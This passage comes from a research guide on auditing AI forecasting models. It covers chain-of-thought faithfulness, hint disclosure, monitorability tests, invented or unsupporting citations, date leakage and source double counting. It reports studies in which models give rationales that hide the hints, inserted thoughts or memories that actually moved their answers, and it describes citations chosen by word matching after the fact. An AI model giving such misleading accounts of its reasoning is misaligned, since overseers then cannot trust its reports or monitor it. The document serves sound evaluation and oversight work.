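The forced answer matched the model's most frequent answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. The rank correlation between the model's confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90 on the main set and 0.87 and 0.78 on the others. Reasoning improved accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and kept the same wrong answer 72% of the time.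 The researchers conclude that the model has largely settled its forecast before it starts to reason.

The 67% may understate the agreement. The smaller model's runs, all with reasoning, matched its most common answer at most 66% of the time, and only 30% at high sampling temperatures. If the larger model varies in a similar way, some of the disagreement on the remaining third of questions comes from chance rather than from the reasoning.

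A model that gives the same answer with and without written reasoning can reach that answer without it, but may still rely on the reasoning when it writes it. To test for this, researchers have to change the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this by inserting thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The models then gave the named answer much less often, so the reasoning did affect their answers. But they seldom mentioned the inserted thought when they explained those answers. Qwen3-235B disclosed the more extreme insertions 17.9% of the time, and disclosure was near zero for most queries across the models.

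The confidence correlation is also measured across many questions, some much easier than others. A model that is confident about easy questions and unsure about hard ones will produce a high correlation even if reasoning changes some forecasts a lot.

To test a revision, the auditor should make the model answer at once, both with and without the articles. Suppose the port model's immediate forecasts average 31% without them and 44% with them. Then the model can make nearly all of the revision without writing its paragraph about the vote. That paragraph may still be accurate, and the removal test can check that. If the immediate forecast instead stays at 31% with the articles and rises to 45% only after reasoning, the written reasoning probably contributed to the revision, and changing individual steps in it becomes worthwhile.

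### What reasoning models disclose more generally

Most research on disclosure uses multiple-choice questions with hints, so that the researcher knows what the influence is. The prompt might state that a professor favours option B, or contain what looks like a leaked answer key. If the model switches to B, its reasoning should mention the hint. A 2025 study by Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 this way and found that, for some types of hint, they disclosed the hint's influence as little as 25% of the time.

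Where an auditor looks for disclosure matters a great deal. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open reasoning models with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. He searched the private reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint:

| Where such words appeared | Share of cases |
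|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share found only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, such words appeared in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its 819 answers. In a forecast, the short paragraph with citations corresponds to the visible answer, so an auditor who reads only that paragraph may miss influences stated openly in the reasoning just before it.

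Young acknowledges that his method is crude. For hints hidden in metadata, the keywords included "source", which a model might use for other reasons. The search would also miss a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems to know". The choice of method can reverse a finding. *Lie to Me* (2026), his companion study of the same 12 models, used a language model to judge the reasoning and found that hints based on a professor's opinion produced the least faithful reasoning of the six types. In the keyword search, the models were most open about those hints. Young reports that changing the classifier alone can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

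His count also includes answers that the models might have given without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that corrects for this. Suppose a model picks B in 60% of runs with the hint and in 20% without it. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of every 60 runs that end in B, or two thirds. If a reader finds the hint credited in half of those runs, the score is

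$$\min\left(\frac{1/2}{2/3},\,1\right) = 0.75$$

Using the uncorrected figure of 50% would have penalized the model for not mentioning the hint in some runs where the hint made no difference. Sarfati and colleagues' removal test needs a similar correction for chance shifts.

A more favourable picture comes from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, who work at Google DeepMind. They had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same output, and several frontier models scored high on difficult benchmarks. These ratings answer a different question, though. An invented but complete argument for a 45% chance of a strike would meet both standards, even if the model had only counted the articles. (The researchers present the method as a complement to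 stress tests of deliberately evasive models.)

OpenAI's tests come closer to the auditor's problem, because some of them change the prompt and ask whether a second model can detect the effect from the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes the suite. OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports that most frontier reasoning models disclosed a good deal, though not everything, and disclosed more when they reasoned at greater length. Follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, also helped, mostly through the new reasoning they prompted and much less through the model's replies. An auditor who asks the port model "Did the mediator affect your forecast?" should therefore read its reasoning about the question, if she can, and not rely on a plain "no".

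Newer models aren't necessarily more open about what changed their answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for most lengths of reasoning, Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. But on two tests, one of which combined health questions with a patient's opinion, the gap remained even when Astra reasoned at length. The change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". The port model treated the mediator similarly. On the same health questions, though, Astra's final answers credited the added information more often than Sol's did, so an auditor can't assume that the private reasoning always reveals more than the final answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls for auditing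 methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

A model tested on past events may also be influenced by its memory of how they ended, which removing articles can't expose. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models told to ignore what they knew after a certain date with models that really didn't know it. Models trained for extended reasoning showed the largest gap between the two conditions, although their reasoning looked the cleanest, with no open use of the forbidden knowledge. If the port dispute had been a real event from before the model's training ended, the rationale could have discussed the vote and the mediator soundly even though the 45% came from a partial memory of a headline. Testing on events that happened after training ended avoids this problem.

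## Checking whether the cited sources support the revision

Removing an article shows whether it changed the port forecast, but the auditor has to read the sources to judge whether it should have. Suppose the rationale for the rise from 30% to 45% makes four statements: the dockworkers have authorised a strike, 90% of them voted in favour, the union went on strike ten years ago, and a strike this year has therefore become more likely. The first two cite the vote article, the third cites the profile of the union's president, and the last has no citation. Checking first that each source exists saves work, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a statement.

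### Existence and date

The port model's articles are in its prompt, so the auditor can match each citation to one of them. A research agent, which searches the web itself and writes a report with links, may cite pages that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 gave in answer to research queries. Between 5% and 18% of a model's links failed to load. For 3% to 13%, the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy either, and the researchers counted those links as invented. (A real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would also count, which could easily happen to a local newspaper's report on a port.)

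The two agents built for long research reports invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that only searched before answering. The gap comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler models. The problem also looks fixable. When Rao and colleagues let three newer models call a link checker as they wrote, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three, including GPT-5.1, which had started at 16%.

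Models that write references from memory have a harder task. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) looked up each reference in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of references that are real with the number of real ones, up to a target of five. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.26 from memory, and Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, scored 0.45. The lookup compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes.

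A source must also predate the forecast. Live forecasts meet this requirement automatically, but many audits use past events, and a search engine's date filter doesn't keep later information out. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Forecasts made from the worst of these pages had a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for forecasts made from pages without later information, and an auditor could easily mistake that difference for skill.

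Publishers update old pages and add links to newer stories, so a page's stated date is weak evidence that everything on it is that old. Even a page with no later text can leak information about later events by appearing in search results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7", restricted to dates before 2022, that returned prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East. Lu and Zhang avoided relying on stated dates by building their own archive and using the time at which a crawler had fetched each page. The pages' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029.

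### Whether the passage says what is claimed

In the port rationale, the vote article supports the first statement but not the second, because it puts the vote in favour at 70%. The profile supports the third. Researchers usually summarise such results with *citation recall*, the share of statements that their citations fully support (here two of four), and *citation precision*, the share of citations that support their statement (here two of three). Dropping the last statement would raise recall to 67%, although it is the only statement about the probability. Neither figure would change if the rationale had mentioned the mediator, with a correct citation, instead of the old strike.

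Both figures depend on who or what decides whether a passage supports a statement. Human raters are the usual reference, but they are slow. Automated alternatives include an *entailment model*, which is a small model trained to estimate whether one text implies another, and a *model judge*, which is a large language model that reads the passage and the statement and follows written instructions. The field has no agreed method. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) found 300 evaluation metrics in 134 papers.

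An entailment model can work well on one kind of text and barely beat guessing on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compares eight automatic scorers with human labels. It measures the chance that a scorer rates a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so 50% is guessing. One entailment model reached 90% on short answers but 53% on a set of long ones. A score based on word similarity reached 69% on the short answers and 91% on the long ones. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, stayed between 73% and 92% on all four sets tested, though it gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

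A second judge may not catch the first one's mistakes, because the two can share errors. On 160 of these items, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other far more than either agreed with people. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83 between the two models and about 0.47 between each model and the human labels.

The choice of scorer can also determine the headline result. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five scorers on the same cited answers from scientific research agents. The share of unsupported citations came out anywhere from about 3% to about 18%. They also tested the scorers on 208 claims with human labels:

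| Scorer | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

If 10 of 100 citations were unsupported, AttrScore-3B would, at these rates, flag about 5 of them and 9 of the 90 supported ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. But the rates clearly don't carry over to the agents' answers. A scorer that accepts only 25% of supported claims would flag about three quarters of any collection of citations, yet none of the five scorers flagged much more than 18% of the agents' citations. An auditor therefore can't correct a scorer's results using error rates measured on a different dataset.

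Goo and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with human labels from the material under audit. The auditor collects citations that people have found unsupported, runs the scorer on them and sorts the scores. With 99 such citations and a target of catching 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold, if it resembles the labelled ones. The guarantee covers only missed errors, so the auditor may still have to read many false alarms.

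Model judges and people seem to agree more when they have less to read. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model judge agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim and 69% of the time on whether the claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge was more lenient. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports agreement of 80% to 95%, depending on the judge and the annotator. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) paired each clinical claim with a verbatim quotation, and any two of the three raters (two people and a model judge) agreed on 89% to 91% of 70 pairs. The samples differ too much for a firm comparison, but a forecaster that quotes the sentence it relies on gives the auditor less to search. Without a quotation, the evidence for a claim may be spread across a whole document.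 *DeepFact* (2026) tested systems on claims from research reports and found that conventional fact-checking pipelines were right at most 58.5% of the time, while its own system, which searches for the details of each claim, was right 83.4% of the time.

### How often citations fail

Language models now usually cite working links to relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the claims. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used a model judge to check the citations. For the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. Among these models, the share of cited claims that the judge found supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

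As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the failures may come from the method, because the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. A sentence the citation was not meant to cover could therefore count as unsupported.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a lower rate among biomedical research agents. The agents invented only 0.7% of the 4,863 identifiers they gave for papers and clinical trials, but 15.9% of the real ones led to a record that did not support the claim. Because the scorer matters so much, the difference between 15.9% and the 23% to 61% implied by Onweller and colleagues doesn't show that the biomedical agents cited more accurately. In both studies, checking whether a source exists catches few of the bad citations.

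### Whether the claim bears on the question

A claim can be accurate and well cited without supporting the revision. If only a full stoppage before 31 December counts as a "yes" to the port question, an overtime ban doesn't qualify, and a vote to strike in January might lower the probability. The auditor has to judge each claim against the resolution criteria, the exact conditions under which the answer will count as "yes".

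In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 forecasting questions with and without news snippets, and found several cases where the news misled a model. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered "no" with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that called a rise to 150% likely, it switched to "yes" with 65% confidence. The headlines described a possible tariff, but the question required one in force. Another question asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The retrieved articles were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered for the trucking show. Both sets of articles might have received passing scores for topical relevance.

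Averaged over the models and subjects, accuracy was 64% without news and 62% with it. Each model answered only 25 questions per subject, so gains in finance and losses in entertainment could partly be chance. (The Brier scores are hard to use. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news but scored 0.40, and a forecaster whose probabilities matched its answers could not have scored worse than 0.34.)

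### Sources that share an origin

Now suppose that the port model's three articles are three newspapers' versions of one agency report. The report covers both the vote and the mediator, so it has a likelihood ratio of 3. A model that treats the articles as independent multiplies the odds by 3 three times:

$$\frac{3}{7}\times 3\times 3\times 3 \approx 11.6 \;\;(92\%), \qquad\qquad \frac{3}{7}\times 3 \approx 1.29 \;\;(56\%)$$

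The second figure is right because, once the agency has sent out its report, a newspaper is about as likely to print it whether or not a strike is coming. The second and third articles therefore have a ratio of 1. To spot such copies, the auditor can look for agency credits and identical quotations or numbers.

Even if three journalists had separately confirmed the vote and the mediator, their reports would not justify 92%. The auditor could be surer of those two facts, but the facts would still have a ratio of 3. Multiplying the articles' ratios makes sense only when each article adds something new about the outcome.

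Expert opinions often overlap in part. Suppose three labour experts each predict a strike, and each is right 75% of the time however a dispute ends, which is again a ratio of 3. If they have all spoken to the same union official, they will tend to be wrong together. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give an exact model of this situation, in which one source informs several reporters and each of them may garble the message. Applied to the three experts, it gives these results:

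| Correlation between the experts' errors | Combined likelihood ratio | Warranted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 72% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 63% |
| 1 | 3 | 56% |

A correlation of only 0.3 already removes most of what the second and third experts would have added.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on problems with two sources and three reports from each, where the prompt stated how dependent the reports were. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. With it, they counted each source once in all 744 cases, and their typical error was 21 points because they discarded good evidence. The smaller gpt-6-luna followed the instruction in only 165 cases, yet its answers improved. The instruction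 made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. It therefore suits reprints of an agency report, but not experts who merely share a contact. News articles don't come with a statement of how dependent they are, so near-perfect answers on these problems don't show that a model would recognise reprints.

Some evidence suggests that models notice repetition without being told. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that, for most models, the effect of a single message did not predict the effect of several, which suggests some sensitivity to shared sources. But the models also weighted messages by their claimed source, even when nothing in the transcript confirmed that source.

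### Agreeing coverage and forecasts

Lu and Zhang measured how agreement affects forecasts. They tested three small forecasting systems on 500 questions with known outcomes, and added misleading articles, all pointing the same way, to the news archive. The noise floor was about 6 points. The control, five balanced articles per question, raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 points.

In the basic system, five articles pointing to "yes" raised the average forecast by 21.5 points, or 18 after subtracting the control. The net effect ranged from 13 to 22 points across the three systems. Among forecasts that began on the opposite side of 50% from the answer the articles supported, 74% crossed over in the basic system. However, 30% of forecasts also crossed upwards with the balanced articles.

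One article raised the average forecast by 13 points and ten raised it by 27, so the later articles added less. If each of five articles had added as much in log odds as the first, the average forecast would have risen from 49% to about 93%, but it rose to only about 71%. The models may have discounted the repetition, or their searches may have missed some of the articles. The shift was between 21 and 22 points whether the articles were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure site.

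One system was told to rely on base rates and keep only the most relevant articles. It forecast better than the basic system on ordinary news, but misleading articles shifted its forecasts further because its filter removed ordinary coverage faster. When the articles opposed its original forecast, its Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. But all three systems were weak to begin with. Always answering 15%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.13. The study doesn't test larger models, which may be harder to mislead.

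Of the remedies, a list of approved publishers removed the effect entirely, but it depends on the system's ability to verify who published an article. Making one forecast per article, plus one with no news, and taking the median cut the effect of five articles from 21.5 points to 13 and the effect of one article to 3. This also improved the basic system's ordinary forecasts, lowering their Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. A filter based on the predictability of the wording was unreliable.

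The median protects a forecast only while the agreeing articles are in the minority. Honest reprints can cause the same problem. If three of four articles carry the same agency report, that report determines the median. Grouping the articles by origin and making one forecast per group would avoid this.

### From a fact to the size of the change

Even if the vote article from the original three passes every check so far, it doesn't show whether the vote should raise the forecast from 30% to 32% or to 50%. A rise of 2 points requires a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and a rise of 20 requires 2.3. The smaller rise would be right if such votes occurred in 70% of disputes that end in a strike and 64% of those that end in a settlement. The larger would be right if the rate for settlements were instead 30%. A news report about one vote is unlikely to contain either rate. Yet a scorer that checks only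 whether the passage supports the statement "the dockworkers have authorised a strike" would give both revisions full marks.

A passage can be enough to verify an ordinary factual answer, but the rationale for a revised probability also needs a source for how often the same evidence appears when the event doesn't happen. In the port example, that would be a record of past disputes, including those that didn't lead to the forecast event.

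The model's own judgment of how much the evidence should change its forecast is unreliable. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a model's confidence did not reflect how unreliable some evidence was, and that irrelevant evidence lowered its confidence on most measures. The tariff forecast shows how large a mistake can be. If the two answers correspond to probabilities of 15% and 65%, the model treated the headlines as more than ten times as likely to appear if such a tariff was coming than if it was not. Few readers would accept that ratio if the rationale stated it, but they might well accept a paragraph that quoted the headlines accurately.

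The auditor also has to compare the size of the revision with all the articles in the prompt, including those that the rationale leaves out. The port model cited the vote, which alone warrants 60%, and the profile, which adds nothing. Its estimate of 45% is therefore 15 points too low, judged by the cited articles. Including the article about the mediator, which the rationale left out, lowers the warranted estimate to 56% and the shortfall to 11 points.

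When nobody has counted past disputes, a range may be the best available standard. If labour researchers agree only that the articles have a combined ratio between 1.5 and 5, the articles support an estimate between 39% and 68%. We can then reject the 92% that comes from counting one agency report three times, but we can't decide between the model's 45% and the exact answer of 56%.

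## Testing whether the model used the sources it cites

The profile of the union's president supports the port model's statement about the old strike, but the forecast stayed at 45% when the auditor removed the profile. The auditor couldn't have discovered this by reading the profile more carefully, because a model that already has an answer, or is biased toward one, can find a passage afterwards that supports the answer just as well as a passage that led to it.

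### Planting the model's own words

Wallat and colleagues designed the test that later studies build on. They reasoned that an irrelevant addition to the documents shouldn't move a faithful citation, provided that the answer stays the same. Their model was Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and which the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test had four steps:

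1. The model received a question with five short Wikipedia extracts and wrote an answer with citations.
2. The researchers copied a cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long ("Emperor penguin", for example), onto the end of a different document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. The researchers checked whether the new answer cited the altered document.

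An unrelated text that ends with the bare words "Emperor penguin" gives no evidence about penguins, so the researchers treated a citation of it as a sign of post-rationalisation. The model cited such a text in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the document was chosen at random, in 57% of cases when the model had judged the document relevant but hadn't cited it, and in 55% when it had cited the document for something else.

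The headline figure of "up to 57%" is therefore the success rate of the most effective trap. The experiment didn't measure the share of unfaithful citations among Command R+'s ordinary answers, which could be much lower. The figure also excludes the roughly one third of cases in which the original statement didn't reappear in the new answer.

### The control that the first design lacked

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence. They copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence into another of the five passages. They counted a case only if the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage.

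They also added a control, the same prompt without the four planted words. The original design needed one because a model may cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to those words. How often this happens depends on the passage. If the passage was in the original prompt but the answer didn't cite it, deleting the planted words restores that prompt. A model that always picks its most probable next word then repeats its original answer, so it never cites the passage in the control. For passages borrowed from a different question, the researchers had to run the control, and the models cited such passages in 17 of 7,625 cases.

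The control matters most for a passage that the model has already cited for another sentence. The researchers selected passages that the answer already cited, so the citation rate without the planted words is 100%. With the planted words, the new answer cites the passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation without the control. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from documents of this kind, so it is hard to interpret without a control.

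When the words were planted in a passage from the original prompt that the model hadn't cited, the model switched its citation to that passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions and in 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions. The combined rate for the three sets was 13%, slightly below the one in seven that Khan and Bhuyan report. The rate was 2.9% on questions drawn from the wider web.

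A likely reason that 14% is so far below 57% is that Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the altered document and keep the original, whereas Qwen could cite the altered document only by dropping the original. Wallat and colleagues also planted the words in documents that the model had identified as relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any uncited passage. The models also differ in size and training, and neither study separates these factors. The control doesn't explain the gap, because it is zero for uncited passages (assuming that Command R+ also answered deterministically). Leaving out the answers in which the statement didn't reappear explains only part of it. Even if none of those answers had cited the altered document, the 57% would have fallen to no less than 36%.

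Both figures show how easily models cite passages whose words match the answer, but they don't quite show that the answer came from memory. A model could read "Heath Ledger" in the correct article, use it, and only then look for a passage to cite by matching the words. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage now contains the words of the answer, so a model that cites it may be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages.

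### Search agents that learned to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to search for information and answer questions. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agents for correct final answers and, in R-Search's case, for steps in the search. None of the rewards depended on citations. If learning to find answers also taught a model to cite what it had used, the planted words should have drawn fewer of the agents' citations.

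Search-R1 and ReSearch scored within 4.3 points of the base model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. R-Search did slightly worse than the base model on all four sets of questions, but only the 3-point difference on the web questions was statistically significant.

The experiment could have missed a modest improvement, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. That is half of the base model's rate on Natural Questions and more than twice its rate on the web questions. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they were trained to search. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the questions in one set, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' citations come from different selections of questions.

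### Changing the fact

A researcher can test whether an answer came from the passages given to the model by changing the relevant fact in them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) picked a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model gives the false value if it relies on the passages and the true one if it relies on memory. When the passages were changed to say that the Seljuk Empire was founded in 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages as support.

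Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify came from memory. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. A reader therefore can't identify an answer from memory by looking for a missing citation.

These rates depend on how the researchers edited the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when they moved the year by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller edit is the better measure. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers forgot to change the passages' titles, and some models took the true year from them. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

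Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models could identify which answers came from memory. The best-known kind of checker did no better than chance. This mainly shows how weak these checkers are, because the cited passages gave a different year from the answer, and a competent checker should have caught the contradiction. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation is right for ordinary retrieval, where even a perfect checker would find that the passage supports the claim, but it doesn't fit their experiment.

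A model that can answer a question from memory may still use the passages it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages in 220 of the 425 cases tested, but when given the edited passages, it followed them in 191 of those 220. So showing that the port model could have reached 45% without the articles doesn't by itself show that it didn't use them.

### How a model decides to cite

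In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out why four copied words would be enough to move a citation. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied one document, which either contained the answer or stated an unrelated fact in a similar form. They also supplied the answer, up to the point where a citation would come. They then measured how much more likely the model was to produce an opening bracket, which starts a citation, than a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which parts of the network changed that likelihood.

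Many components contributed to the citation. An early layer processes the name "Uganda" in the document, and the result passes to the same name in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, copying the activation at that one word from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation. The network seems to mark a name in the question when it also occurs in the document, and later layers use this mark.

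The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive for the citation, although it should matter a great deal if the citation depended on the model having taken its answer from the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a shallow process running alongside the production of the answer may determine whether the model cites. Making the components they had found 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers.

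The evidence that the process is shallow is incomplete. The unrelated documents were random facts about other subjects, so the model could tell a useful document from a useless one just by matching the name. A harder test would include unhelpful documents that match the name, such as one about Uganda's coffee exports. The study also tested only one small model, with one document at a time, and didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than they appear to.

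If forecasting models choose citations in a similar way, they could easily cite the profile of the union's president because it names the union and describes a strike, even if it has no bearing on the forecast.

### Comparing cited and uncited articles

All of these experiments use factual questions, so applying their results to forecasts is an inference. The problem could be smaller in forecasting, since a model can't remember the result of a dispute that is still going on. It could also be larger, because a model can form an expectation from past disputes and then look for articles that fit it. A forecast also draws on several articles at once, which makes it easier to credit the wrong one.

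The planting test needs little change. The auditor copies "voted to authorise a strike" from the rationale onto the end of an irrelevant article and runs the model again. The vote article is still there, so the prompt contains no new evidence and the forecast should stay at 45%. If the citation moves to the irrelevant article, the model is choosing its citations by their wording. The test doesn't show whether the vote moved the forecast. To find that out, the auditor has to remove articles.

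*AttriBoT* (2024) defines the importance of a source as the fall in the log probability of the model's response when the source is missing. This is a poor measure for a rationale, whose wording nearly always changes when a cited article is missing. The auditor can use the log odds of the forecast in its place:

$$\Delta_i = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_{-i}}{1-p_{-i}}$$

where *p* is the average forecast with all the articles and *p*₋ᵢ is the average without article *i*. In the port example, the forecast fell to 23% without the vote article and rose to 54% without the mediator article. The vote therefore moved the log odds by +1.01, the mediator by −0.36 and the profile by nothing.

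The rationale cites the vote and the profile but not the mediator. To test whether the cited articles were the influential ones, the auditor pairs each cited article with each uncited one and counts how often the cited article moved the forecast more, ignoring direction. The vote moved it more than the mediator did, and the profile moved it less. The cited article therefore had the larger effect in one of the two pairs, which is the share expected if the model chose its citations at random. Two pairs are too few to draw a conclusion from, but a share close to 50% over hundreds of questions would mean that the citations carry no information about what moved the forecasts.

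A high share can also mislead. A model that cites any article that names the union will tend to cite relevant articles, which also tend to move forecasts. Its citations could then match the movements even though it chose them because they named the union. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts can reduce this problem by pairing each cited article with an equally relevant uncited one.

Forecasts can change when the same prompt is run again, which makes the control harder to get right than in the experiments on factual questions. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tests the effect of false news on forecasting systems. Running its stock questions again without adding any article reversed 17% of the forecasts that the false article was meant to overturn. A genuine article changed 22% of the stock forecasts, and the false one changed 64%. Without the plain repeat, an auditor might have attributed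 far too much of that 22% to the genuine article. Removing an uncited article can't replace this control, because that article may have the kind of silent influence that Sarfati and colleagues looked for. The auditor should therefore repeat the full prompt, and also measure the effect of removing an article on an unrelated subject.

### Reading the results

Suppose a rationale cites one article and leaves out another, and the average forecast with both articles is 45%. The table gives some possible results, assuming enough runs to rule out chance.

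| Without the cited article | Without the uncited article | Without both | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 45% | 23% | The forecast depended on the cited article. The uncited one had no detectable effect. |
| 23% | 54% | 30% | The cited article raised the forecast, and the uncited one lowered it silently. |
| 45% | 30% | 30% | The uncited article raised the forecast, and the citation credits the wrong source. |
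| 45% | 45% | 45% | Neither article had a detectable effect. The citation may be post-rationalised, or the model may have the same information from elsewhere. |
| 45% | 45% | 23% | The articles are redundant. The forecast depended on what they have in common. |
| 34% | 34% | 24% | Each article raised the forecast, or the model was counting articles. |

The auditor can settle the last case by replacing one of the articles with an irrelevant one of similar length. If the model only counts articles, its probability will stay at 45%.

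Redundant articles are the most likely to mislead an auditor, because removing the cited article alone gives the same result as for a post-rationalised citation. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens with long documents that state the same fact in several places, such as a chart and the text beside it. They covered either the location that a benchmark listed as the source of the answer or every copy of the fact they had found. Between 41% and 56% of the models' correct answers survived when they covered the listed location but failed when they covered all the copies. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of correct answers survived the smaller removal and 53% the larger one. (The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers had chosen cases that contained a copy.)

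Removing every copy of the fact shows that the answer depends on it, but Yuan and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which copy the model used. If two newspapers report the vote, an auditor who finds the pattern in the fifth row should accept a citation to either.

More elaborate ways of sharing out credit don't solve this. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows that two identical models each receive half of the credit, although either could be removed without loss. Likewise, if news of the vote shifts the log odds by 1.0, two reports of it would each receive about 0.5. Two articles with different facts, each worth 0.5, would receive the same scores as those two reports.

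The model may also already expect what an article reports. Abbas and colleagues found that removing passages was a weak way to tell which answers came from memory, because a model can still reach the same answer from memory or from the other passages. Changing a fact instead makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, so the model has to follow one or the other. In the port example, the auditor can rewrite the vote article to report that the dockworkers rejected a strike, and change the headline and every other mention of the vote to match.

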